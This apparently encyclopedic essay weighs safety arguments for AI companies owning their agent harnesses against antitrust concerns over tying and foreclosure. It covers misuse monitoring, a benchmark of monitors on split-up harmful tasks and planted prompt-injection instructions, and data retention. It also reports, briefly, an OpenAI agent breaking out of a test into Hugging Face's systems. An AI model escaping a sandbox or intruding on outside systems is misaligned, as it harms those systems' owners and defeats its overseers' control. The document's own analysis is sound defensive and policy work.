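# Safety arguments for vertical integration of AI tools and their conflict with antitrust law

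## AI stacks, closed tools and tying

The AI stack is the set of layers behind an AI product: the chips, the cloud data centres that house them, the model, the tool or agent software that applies the model to tasks, and the device or app through which people reach it. Vertical integration means that one company owns two or more successive layers. Most large AI companies now do, and some also decide which outside products may connect to what they own. They often give safety as a reason, arguing that a company that controls the tools can see how people use its model and stop those who use it to do harm. Antitrust authorities have grounds to distrust the same control, because a company can use it to keep rivals out of the market.

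### One request through the stack

When a developer types "fix this bug" into a coding agent on a laptop, the request goes to a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it files, tools and instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's harness, Codex, handles such a request.

Codex puts the developer's three-word message at the end of a package that also contains standing instructions for the model, a list of available tools (one of which runs commands on the laptop), a note on file permissions and network access, and the name of the current folder. It sends the package to an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model or operating system. A server behind the API turns the package into a prompt and runs the model on it, which engineers call inference. The output is either a final answer or a request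 for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot run that command itself, so the harness runs it on the laptop, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

In *How OpenAI Codex Works*, ByteByteGo explains that the model does the reasoning, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs and manages permissions. In its example, an agent fixing a bug in a login module might open a handful of files and run the project's own tests to find the failures. It would then change the code, test it, correct a style error and test it one last time.

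Codex sends the conversation so far with each call, including the results of earlier tool calls, until it grows long enough to need condensing. Whoever runs the API therefore receives a fairly full account of the work, although under some customers' terms OpenAI does not keep the data. But anything the harness does not send stays on the laptop. Codex also confines only its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and tools the developer adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes.

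Each layer of an AI stack can have a different owner. The laptop's operating system may come from Apple, the harness from a start-up, the model from Anthropic, the cloud from Amazon and the chips from Nvidia. Google, by contrast, could own nearly all the layers. Even OpenAI's harness, Codex, does not need OpenAI's model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as model-agnostic because users can point it at any server that supports the same type of API.

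### Hosting, closing, tying and releasing

Arguments about safety and competition in AI regularly confuse four arrangements, and a good reason for one often doesn't justify another.

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes how customers send prompts through an API and get outputs back, without access to the model's code, training data or weights (the numbers that training produces). Because the developer operates the server, it can refuse a request or suspend an account no matter who wrote the software that sent the request. A developer can therefore host a model without owning the tools that call it. OpenAI, for example, supplied its models to Cursor, another company's coding tool, for nearly four years. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that with large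 partners it typically relies on custom contracts to secure compliance with its terms and "safety at scale". A company needs such a contract only because it does not own the partner's tool.

**A closed stack** is an integrated stack whose owner decides which outside products may connect to it. Integration alone does not close a stack. SpaceX, which already owned the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of the Cursor harness on 14 August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). 李 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 与 SpaceX 达成协议，将 AI 模型接入 Grok Build* that SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November and kept other companies' models in it. A stack can also be partly closed. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, list ways a model provider could disadvantage a rival tool without cutting it off or charging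 it more: slower responses, more errors, shorter context limits, and features that arrive late or never.

A **tie** exists when a company supplies one product only to customers who also take a second product, or who agree not to get that second product elsewhere. A developer that sold access to its model only to users of its own coding tool would be tying the tool to the model. Refusing to supply a rival is different, as the Cursor dispute shows. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor in November. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that developers could still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly through their own API keys. The plan would have removed a rival's convenient access and given Codex some benefit, but on those terms nobody would have had to take Codex to get the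 model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI dropped the plan on 2 December, under a new deal that keeps its models in Grok Build.

**An open-weight model** is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without its developer's involvement. Cursor built its in-house model, Composer 2.5, by further training the open-weight Kimi K2.5 on data from its own users, according to TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026). The label "open" can overstate what is released. Stucke and Ezrachi relay computer scientists' complaint that Meta released Llama 2 as open source but withheld its training data and training code. Still, once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer cut off a rival's use of the model or monitor it for abuse. Vipra and Korinek observed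 in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) that open models ease worries about concentration but add to the risk of malicious use.

### What antitrust law protects

Antitrust law protects competition, the pressure that makes sellers improve their products and hold down prices, rather than individual competitors. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Brown Shoe* in 1962. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting rivals out rather than by offering a better product. European law forbids dominant companies to abuse their position. None of these rules makes it unlawful in itself to own several layers of a stack, and there is a sound economic reason for that. When a model developer merges with the firm that deploys the model, the licence fee between them disappears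 and the merged firm has more to gain from adapting the model well. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses this case and traces the possible harm to a requirement in its main benchmark that all deployment use the merged firm's own model, even where a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt.

The legal worry is foreclosure, or denying rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete. Authorities can review mergers that threaten foreclosure and challenge conduct that causes it, but they have much less power to order a company to deal with its rivals. Besanson and Celani cite the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision as a limit on that remedy in the United States. The EU has gone further with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes access duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission designates. Some of those duties concern interoperability, the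 ability of outside products to work with a system's functions.

A company accused of foreclosure may offer a safety justification, claiming that its restriction on rivals is needed to prevent harm. The usual reply is that a less restrictive alternative would achieve the same legitimate aim with less harm to competition. Courts have their own tests for weighing these arguments.

Antitrust law can also discourage companies from working on safety together, since Section 1 applies to agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that the threat of scrutiny may deter AI developers from joint safety research, and quotes Anthropic asking for clarity on this issue. A company that coordinates safety work among its own divisions does not face that particular problem.

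### Who owns what in late 2026

Google comes closest to owning the whole stack. TechTalks lists layers from chips to applications and calls Google the only company native to all of them. Google also has the Android operating system. The other companies began at one layer and expanded into others. OpenAI started with models and in June 2026 unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed with Broadcom. Anthropic has a chip design team of 15, according to a report in The Information cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February and then entered the coding tools market through an acquisition. Fortune (2026) lists the rival products in that market as Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules.

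| Company | Chips | Data centres | Models | Coding tool | Reach to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Jules | Search, Workspace, Android |
| Microsoft | Own designs, plus Nvidia's | Azure | MAI, Phi | GitHub Copilot | Windows, Microsoft 365 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, first deployment due by the end of 2026 | With partners | GPT | Codex | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | In design | With FluidStack; also rents from SpaceX | Claude | Claude Code | Claude app |
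| SpaceX | Mostly Nvidia's | Colossus | Grok | Grok Build | X |

Amazon has its own chips and cloud and a stake in Anthropic. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models for years, then released the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026. Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker, publishes open models called Nemotron and has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models. The US Department of Justice is inquiring about that purchase. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that European regulators are examining Nvidia's pledge to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware.

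These companies are less self-contained than the table makes them look. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to TechTalks, and its Claude models compete with Grok inside SpaceX's own coding tool. Not everyone in the industry thinks a single owner is best. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that businesses should keep the harness separate from the model so that they can swap models at any time, according to ZURB's *The Giants Stopped Renting the Agent Stack*. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells tools that run on other firms' models. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in August that the company should be a platform and should not build every AI application itself, a remark discussed in 凤凰网's *全栈AI，其实是个陷阱？* ("Is full-stack AI actually a trap?", 2026).

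Most of the reasons for integrating are commercial, and companies say so openly. When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, it explained the advantage of a "full-stack" design in terms of speed, reliability and cost. IDC similarly argues that a model and harness built together can be matched in how they plan tasks, handle files and run code. These benefits are real, and a company may rely on them in court, but they are not safety benefits. A company that integrated for speed still has to show separately that it shuts out rivals for safety.

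### The safety argument, link by link

Companies seldom set out their whole safety argument in one place. Put in general form, it is a chain of four claims:

1. People use AI systems to do serious harm.
2. Monitoring reduces that harm.
3. Adequate monitoring needs integration, so the company must own the tools as well as the model.
4. Integration protects people only if the company excludes outside tools.

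The conclusion depends on all four claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be about 41 percent sure that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Harm is the easiest part of a safety argument to establish in general, but also the easiest to stretch too far in a particular case. Stucke and Ezrachi cite fears that non-experts could use foundation models to make biological or chemical weapons or to launch powerful cyberattacks. A company that restricts its strongest model can point to these dangers. If the same restriction also covers a small model that cleans up spreadsheets, the company needs another reason to restrict that model.

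The monitoring claim is about misuse monitoring, which means examining requests, outputs and account behaviour to detect and stop harmful use. The claim fails if the company notices abuse too late or does nothing about it. It also fails if the people the company catches move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors and do the same harm there, although monitoring may still have delayed them or left them with a less capable model.

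As in the bug-fixing example, the company that hosts the model receives the prompts and tool results no matter who made the harness, so it can do a good deal of monitoring without owning the harness. Ownership adds telemetry, the usage data that a tool reports back to its maker, and the power to change the tool itself, which may be worth a lot. But a company that can prove only that integration helps monitoring, not that monitoring requires it, has to explain how much it helps and why a contract could not require an outside toolmaker to report the same data.

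Excluding other harnesses is a further step, because a company can own a harness and monitor through it while still letting others connect. The best argument for exclusion is that if outside tools are monitored less closely, abusers will move to them and the monitoring will catch only the careless. That argument is strong when the company cannot hold outside tools to its own standard, and it weakens with every condition the company could set and enforce. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell which is the case. Besanson and Celani observe that a provider can plausibly attribute unequal treatment to capacity limits, safety or abuse prevention, while rivals can see little of how it decides who gets what.

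## What a provider can monitor when it also owns the tool

Someone who wants an AI agent's help with a dangerous project can split the work into what look like ordinary programming or research tasks. The purpose may become clear only to someone who sees many of the tasks together and knows what the agent did on the user's machine. The safety argument for owning the tool is strongest in these cases. A company that runs the model and also makes the tool can record what the agent's commands did, connect sessions from the same installation, stop an action before it happens and release a fixed version of the tool the same day. An outside toolmaker might keep sparse records, employ nobody to read them and hesitate to cut off a paying customer.

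Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over several sessions and accounts, so a company cannot catch it by checking each exchange separately and then deleting it. The company has to keep the data for a while and compare exchanges. This is a good reason to store data, but it justifies owning the tool only if the tool's owner sees something important that the API operator misses.

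### From the account to the repair

Monitoring involves roughly eight steps, and how much a provider can do at each one depends on how it supplies the model.

| Step | API only | API and own harness | Model on another company's cloud | Open weights, run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity | The paying account, perhaps a toolmaker with many users | Each user's login and installation | The cloud company knows the customer | Unknown |
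| Prompt and context | Whatever the harness sends | Also what the harness leaves out | Held by the cloud company | Invisible |
| Automated classifiers | On the server | On the server and the device | Usually run by the cloud company | Only if the user installs them |
| Tool calls | Requests, and results sent back to the model | Also what ran on the device, if the tool records it | As for an API, but seen by the cloud company | Invisible |
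| Patterns across sessions and accounts | Yes, if the provider keeps data | Yes, with better links between sessions | Within that cloud | Invisible |
| Human review | Yes, if the terms allow it | Yes, if the terms allow it | By the cloud company or the customer | None |
| Suspension | Can block the account | Can also disable the tool | Usually through the cloud company | Impossible |
| Repair | Model and classifiers | Also the tool | Through the cloud company | Future versions only |

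An API provider knows which account paid for a request. If that account belongs to a toolmaker, thousands of people may be using it, and the provider cannot tell them apart unless the toolmaker attaches a user ID to each request. A provider that owns the tool can tell users apart by their logins. Stolen credentials undermine both arrangements. Traffic sent with a stolen API key, for example, appears under the name of the key's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

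*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists what the vendor of a hosted model receives with each call: the input, output, time, session and account. The vendor can see what the agent does on the machine it runs on, or in the outside world, only through the tool results that the harness sends back. It cannot see how the operator processed the text before sending it.

Classifiers on the server score inputs and outputs for signs of harm and can block a request immediately, whichever harness sent it. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus spread more easily. The block led Anthropic's investigators to a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists covert access to its models. In two other cases, both involving toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic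 had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and this research could have led to medicines as well as poisons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot sort such cases by content alone and also needs information about the account and the institution behind it.

Tool calls show what an agent is doing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much this matters, using about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. In some, a user split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. In others, an outsider planted an instruction in something the agent read, such as an email, and the agent obeyed it. Each monitor's score is how reliably it ranked harmful transcripts above harmless ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

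A monitor that read only the agent's current message scored 0.90 on the split-up projects. One that read the whole conversation and judged the requests together scored 0.96 on those projects but only 0.52 on planted instructions. When this second monitor judged the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.985 on planted instructions and lost less than 0.01 on split-up projects.

That is good evidence for monitoring actions, but weak evidence for owning the harness. These monitors used only the transcript, and an API provider already receives most of it.

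Some abuse is visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. No single exchange revealed the deception, because each looked like ordinary role play. The largest operation by volume was distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which at the peak used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. To find such networks, Anthropic looks for irregular activity and signals in account metadata, and any API provider can do the same. Anthropic regards distillation as a safety problem because its safeguards do not carry over to the copy. It also had a commercial reason to stop Alibaba, which was copying a product that Anthropic sells.

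After an automated flag, a person may check whether the misuse is real. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can read business customers' conversations with its most capable models, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company can then suspend the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, about one in nine. The bans include breaches of terms and of regional rules, so the total is not a count of dangerous users. The success rate on appeal also doesn't measure how many people lost their accounts wrongly and never appealed.

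Providers usually fix a weakness by improving a classifier or the model. If the weakness is in the harness, a provider that owns the tool can fix it directly, while one that only supplies the API has to persuade the toolmaker to fix it and may have to suspend the tool's access in the meantime.

When a model runs on another company's cloud, that company may do most of the monitoring instead of the developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see customers' prompts or the logs. When people rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host can keep logs for each account, but the developer doesn't see them.

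### What the harness adds

If an agent runs a script, the transcript shows the command and its output, but it may not show other files the script opened or computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes an operating-system-level recorder that captures every program started, file accessed and outside computer contacted. Its developers point out that an agent can pass every test of its final result and still have done things unrelated to the task.

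A company that owns the harness must still build the recorder and persuade users to accept it before it can get such records. Someone else who controls the machine, such as the user's employer, could also install one. If the user is the abuser, data from their machine is less trustworthy than what the provider records on its server.

A provider that owns the tool can observe the device, identify each user separately, stop a command before it runs, and make repairs faster. To secure these abilities by contract instead, it would have to negotiate with each toolmaker and check that each one complies, which takes more work as the number of tools grows.

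Little public evidence shows how much owning the tool improves detection. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80 percent of these users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. This supports integration in one way, because if most of the abuse happens in the coding tool, better visibility there would cover most of it.

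But the figure has at least two explanations. Claude Code may attract attackers because it is good at the work they want done, or Anthropic may be better at catching them there. Telling these apart would require knowing how many harmful users each route had, including those nobody caught.

Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Scores did not differ significantly between people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools. This is weak evidence against a large gain from owning the tool, since a much clearer view of what attackers achieved might be expected to raise Claude Code users' scores. The evidence is weak because the study did not set out to compare detection methods.

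The threat reports have a similar problem, because they list only the operations that the company caught. Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards "generally effective" in its August 2025 report, but such a list cannot establish that without some estimate of the operations the company missed. The company describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable ones and warns that they are not typical. It found misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in only one of those cases, which involved distillation. The reason may be strong safeguards, undetected misuse, or the short time that Fable 5 was available, which was less than three of the nine months that the report covers.

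Trends are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of the banned cyber users in the first half of their study as medium risk or higher, and 56 percent in the second half, but they accept that better detection may account for part of the rise.

As Anthropic describes them, none of the detections above depended on data available only from a harness. Harness telemetry may still have helped, but Anthropic has not published a comparison of the same traffic with and without it.

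### A worked example

A comparison of monitoring with and without the provider's own harness would have to measure how many more harmful sessions the harness helps catch. As an invented example, suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 200 are harmful, each by a different user. Monitoring through the API catches 120 of the harmful sessions. Telemetry from the harness raises this to 150, so integration catches 30 more.

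Some of the people behind those 30 sessions will keep trying. If a third of them move to an unmonitored model and do the same harm there, integration has prevented 20 cases. If that model is weaker and gives those ten people only half as much help, one might count their cases as half prevented and put the benefit at 25.

A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 1,000 of the 999,800 harmless sessions. Together with the 150 correct flags, that makes 1,150, of which only about 13 percent are correct. Automatic suspension is therefore risky, and human review matters. With API monitoring alone and the same false-positive rate, about 11 percent of flags would be correct, so telemetry raises the share slightly. If telemetry caused another 300 false alarms, however, reviewers would have to examine ten innocent sessions for each additional case caught.

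Laboratory tests often allow far more false alarms. Pramod and colleagues let their monitors flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. At that limit, a monitor would flag about 100,000 harmless sessions in the invented example. Even if it caught 95 percent of the harmful ones, only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

The benefit of excluding other tools is smaller than the benefit of telemetry. Suppose 60 percent of the harmful sessions already go through the provider's own harness, and telemetry is equally useful everywhere. Then 18 of the 30 additional catches require no exclusion, and the other 12 depend on forcing everyone else onto the provider's tool. If contracts with outside toolmakers could secure enough data to catch six of those 12, exclusion would account for the other six, or four if a third of the users moved elsewhere.

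Four cases in 200 could matter a great deal if they involved biological weapons, but very little if they involved spam. A company that offers a safety justification should therefore be able to state both how many additional cases it catches and which harms they involve.

### Users who go elsewhere

Displacement, in which users blocked by one model's safeguards move to another model, is well documented. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards. The platform for life scientists used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned its operator's accounts, but the operator was back within days.

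Displacement can still reduce harm. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu ended up on Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. But those classifiers ran on the server and would have worked just as well with an outside harness.

Other abusers use several companies' models at once, so no provider sees the whole operation. In the dating-app network, Claude held the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for human workers to send, and a third model produced the profile pictures. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding people who used more than one AI model. Four months later, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), it added that such activity is seldom confined to one platform and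 usually involves websites and social media accounts as well.

The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence operations. Much of the harm in such schemes happens in messages and posts on other companies' services, where a coding tool's telemetry would be of little use. Companies would probably learn more about these operations by sharing what they know with one another than by monitoring their own users more closely. Anthropic says it shares findings with other AI companies, although the antitrust worries about cooperation between competitors apply to this sharing too.

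Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent without owning its harness. An authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference code, where a harmful agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's vendor finds the account by searching its logs for the signal within a narrow time window. Detection was nearly perfect in tests with operators who made no effort to hide, and the researchers designed subtler signals for operators who try to hide.

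The method needs a cooperative vendor that keeps logs, so it does not work for models that people run themselves. It also shows how useful an API provider's records can be when someone outside supplies the missing information. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face saw the attack and OpenAI saw something odd in its test, but nobody knew the agent was OpenAI's until the two investigations were connected.

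### Data retention and privacy

Many business customers have zero data retention contracts, which forbid the provider to keep their data. Owning the tool does not remove this limit, because companies could also use Claude Code under such contracts. Some misuse came through these channels. After the May bans, users of the life-science platform continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

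In June 2026 Anthropic ended the exemption for its most capable models, and it now requires 30 days of retention wherever customers use them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this policy as one that follows the model, so a customer can accept the retention rule without accepting Anthropic's harness.

At first the rule caused problems for customers who had chosen another company's cloud for its privacy. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that anyone using Fable 5 through Bedrock had to let their prompts and outputs go from AWS to Anthropic. Hospitals had agreements with AWS for handling health records and did not know whether these covered Anthropic. A German user expected the change to rule the model out for many European companies. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the change removed the main reason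 to use Bedrock, that the model's supplier never saw the customer's data.

The arrangement later changed. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself now stores all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, runs the automated checks and reviews flagged material. It does not share the stored data with Anthropic. AWS described detection in an earlier version of its rules as fully automated, with no human review. For most of the OpenAI models it offers, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged.

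This counts against any claim that monitoring requires integration. AWS neither developed the model nor owns the harness, yet it now provides 30 days of retention, pattern detection and human review for the same model. It may monitor less well than Anthropic would. For instance, it cannot compare its customers' sessions with those of people who use Claude directly. But Anthropic accepts the arrangement for one of its most capable models.

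Anthropic's newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, goes further by letting customers keep the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 companies, and its supporters include Cognition and Factory, which make their own coding agents. The main weakness is that a dishonest customer would review its own flags. That may be tolerable for a large bank, which has its own reasons to catch a rogue employee, but less so for an unknown reseller.

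While customers wait for the system, Anthropic is letting eligible ones use Fable with zero retention. For Bedrock, this lasts until the end of 2026. Anthropic probably judged that these customers posed little risk, since it probably would not have allowed this if it thought every unmonitored month was intolerably dangerous. That is sensible, but a company that makes such exceptions for trusted customers should explain why it could not make them for trusted toolmakers.

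OpenAI has tried to avoid the choice. Its earlier safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each exchange separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find risks that emerge across several interactions. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that when OpenAI announced the system in August, outsiders could not check the central claim that it could trace patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. The company planned to publish a white paper in September.

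Collecting telemetry from a device would reduce privacy further. A full record of the files opened and computers contacted covers things the user never chose to send to the model, including other people's information. A provider that wants this data for safety should be willing to use it only for that purpose, especially if the user works for a competitor.

### One company in control

Central control lets a company act quickly, but one decision can then affect every user. InfoQ reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US government export-control directive. Access returned on 1 July. The directive would have stopped these models whatever harness people used, so the risk comes mainly from hosting. Integration makes the consequences worse, because a team whose harness accepts only one company's models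 has to replace the harness as well as the model, whereas an independent harness can be switched to another company's model.

Smaller interventions can be hard to notice. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 can pass questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, which Anthropic says happens in under 5 percent of sessions. That could still mean tens of thousands of sessions in every million, most of them presumably innocent. A weaker answer harms a user much less than a ban, so a higher error rate may be acceptable, provided that users know what happened. Otherwise they cannot tell a safety measure from a bad answer, or object to it. It took a backlash for Anthropic to promise to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI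 will now tell users*.

### Whether outsiders can check

Nearly all the public figures on AI companies' monitoring come from the companies themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that nobody should rely on companies to assess themselves, and propose independent audits with secure access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and covers the whole organisation. The fourth would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

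Even a second-level audit could provide good evidence about a claim that integration improves monitoring. An auditor could take confirmed cases of misuse, remove the harness telemetry and count how many the API-side systems would still have caught. This sample would be biased because it could include only misuse that somebody had already found. So the auditor should also plant harmless test cases that resemble misuse, run them through both the provider's harness and an outside one, and compare the results. In the invented example, this would show whether telemetry adds 30 catches, five or none.

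Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change, so they want automated checks between deeper reviews. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, because a company that pays for an audit may look for a lenient auditor. Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than companies may suggest, because an auditor could publish how many test cases each arrangement caught without revealing how the detectors work or what any customer wrote.

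## How tying can shut out rivals or improve a product

A provider that catches more abuse through its own tool may also make more money by keeping other tools out. Economists have argued since the 1950s about when excluding rivals is profitable. The question matters here because a company's safety justification is more believable if it gains nothing commercially from the exclusion, and needs better evidence if it gains a lot.

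### One monopoly profit

Suppose one company owns the only good AI model, and users will pay up to 100 a month for that model plus any tool that runs it. Supplying the model to another user costs the company nothing. A tool costs 20 per user to supply, and competition keeps its price at 20. The company can sell the model alone for 80 and let users buy any tool for 20. Or it can sell the model only with its own tool and charge 100 for the pair. Supplying the tool costs it 20, so it earns 80 either way. If it charged 80 for the model and 40 for the tool, nobody would buy, because the total would be 120.

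Tying can even lose the company money. If a better outside tool makes the combination worth 110, and competition still keeps that tool's price at 20, the company can charge 90 for the model. With a tie, the company would give up the extra 10.

This is the Chicago argument, named after the university where it began. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's version, in which a customer will pay $1 for a calculation that takes one second of computer time and ten punch cards. A computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the second and let the customer buy cards elsewhere at a cent each. If it instead makes the customer buy its own cards at ten cents each, it has to give the computer time away, because the cards already cost the customer $1.

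Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, recounts that American courts and agencies largely accepted this reasoning and came to regard most vertical integration as a way to cut costs or improve products. An AI company could use the same reasoning to defend a closed stack. It would argue that excluding rivals earns it no extra profit, so it must have some other reason, such as safety. That defence depends on the assumptions behind the example.

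### When tying pays

Whinston mainly criticized the Chicago argument for assuming that toolmakers could survive at any size, even though they have to pay their engineers however few customers they have.

Suppose an outside toolmaker spends 6,000 a month on engineers and 20 on each user. Users value its tool at 5 more than the model owner's tool, so it can charge 25 while the owner sells at cost. It has 1,600 customers, of whom 1,000 use the tool with the dominant model and 600 use it with other models. They bring in 8,000 a month above the cost of serving them, which leaves 2,000 after paying the engineers.

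Then the model's owner ties its own tool to the model. The toolmaker loses the 1,000 customers and closes, because the 3,000 it earns from the other 600 isn't enough to pay its engineers. The owner can now sell its own tool to those 600 people for, say, 30 instead of 20, and earn 6,000. The tie costs the owner at most 5,000, because it could have gained no more than 5 from each of the 1,000 people by letting them use a better tool, so it comes out at least 1,000 ahead.

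This result depends on the 600 customers who use other models. Whinston proved that if every use of the tool requires the monopolist's product, and each user needs one of each, the monopolist never gains by tying to drive a toolmaker out. It earns more by letting the good tool raise demand for its own product. Tying can be profitable when the tool has other uses, or when users have a second-best model to fall back on. The second-best model limits what the monopolist can charge for its own, so the monopolist can no longer collect the value of a good outside tool through its model's price. Both conditions are common in AI, where coding tools often work with several companies' models and users can fall back on open-weight ones.

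The effect of a tie also depends on how easily the company can reverse it. In Whinston's simplest model, a tie that is only a pricing policy has no effect, but one built into the product's design takes business from rivals, because a company that can sell its main product only in a bundle has to price the bundle low enough to keep those sales. IBM faced accusations of this kind for building more memory into its central processors, as did Kodak for a film and camera format that didn't fit other makers' products. An AI company would make a similar commitment if it built a model that works only through its own harness. A tie in its terms of service would be a weaker commitment, because the company can rewrite those terms in a day.

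Such a tie doesn't always harm society as a whole. When a toolmaker closes, users may face higher prices and less variety, but society no longer pays its fixed costs. In the example, society saves 6,000 on engineers and loses 8,000 in tool quality (1,600 users at 5 each). With other numbers, the savings could exceed the loss.

A tool business can also be a route into the model market. Cursor took roughly this route when it used data from its tool's users to train Composer. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, showed how a monopolist can use a tie to protect its main product from a future competitor. Suppose a start-up expects its tool to earn 30 this year and 30 next year, when it could also launch a model that would earn 65. The tool costs 40 to develop and the model costs 60. The start-up goes ahead because it expects to earn 125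 in total and spend 100. If the dominant company ties, the start-up earns nothing this year and can expect only 95 next year, so it develops neither product and the dominant company keeps its monopoly in models.

In a later paper, *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* (2005), Carlton and Waldman warned that this strategy works only under special conditions. Technology must be changing quickly, and the market must have large economies of scale or network effects (a product becomes more valuable as more people use it). AI plausibly meets these conditions, but that doesn't show that any particular company is following the strategy.

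The same paper also describes a case in which tying is profitable even though every use of the tool requires the monopolist's product. People who have learned one tool find it hard to switch, so whoever sells them the first version will probably sell them the upgrade. The monopolist may tie early to win those later sales, even if a rival's tool is better. *Tying in Evolving Industries, When Future Entry Cannot be Deterred* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2019) likewise found that a company may give up profit now to exclude a more efficient rival, even when the tie can't protect its main product.

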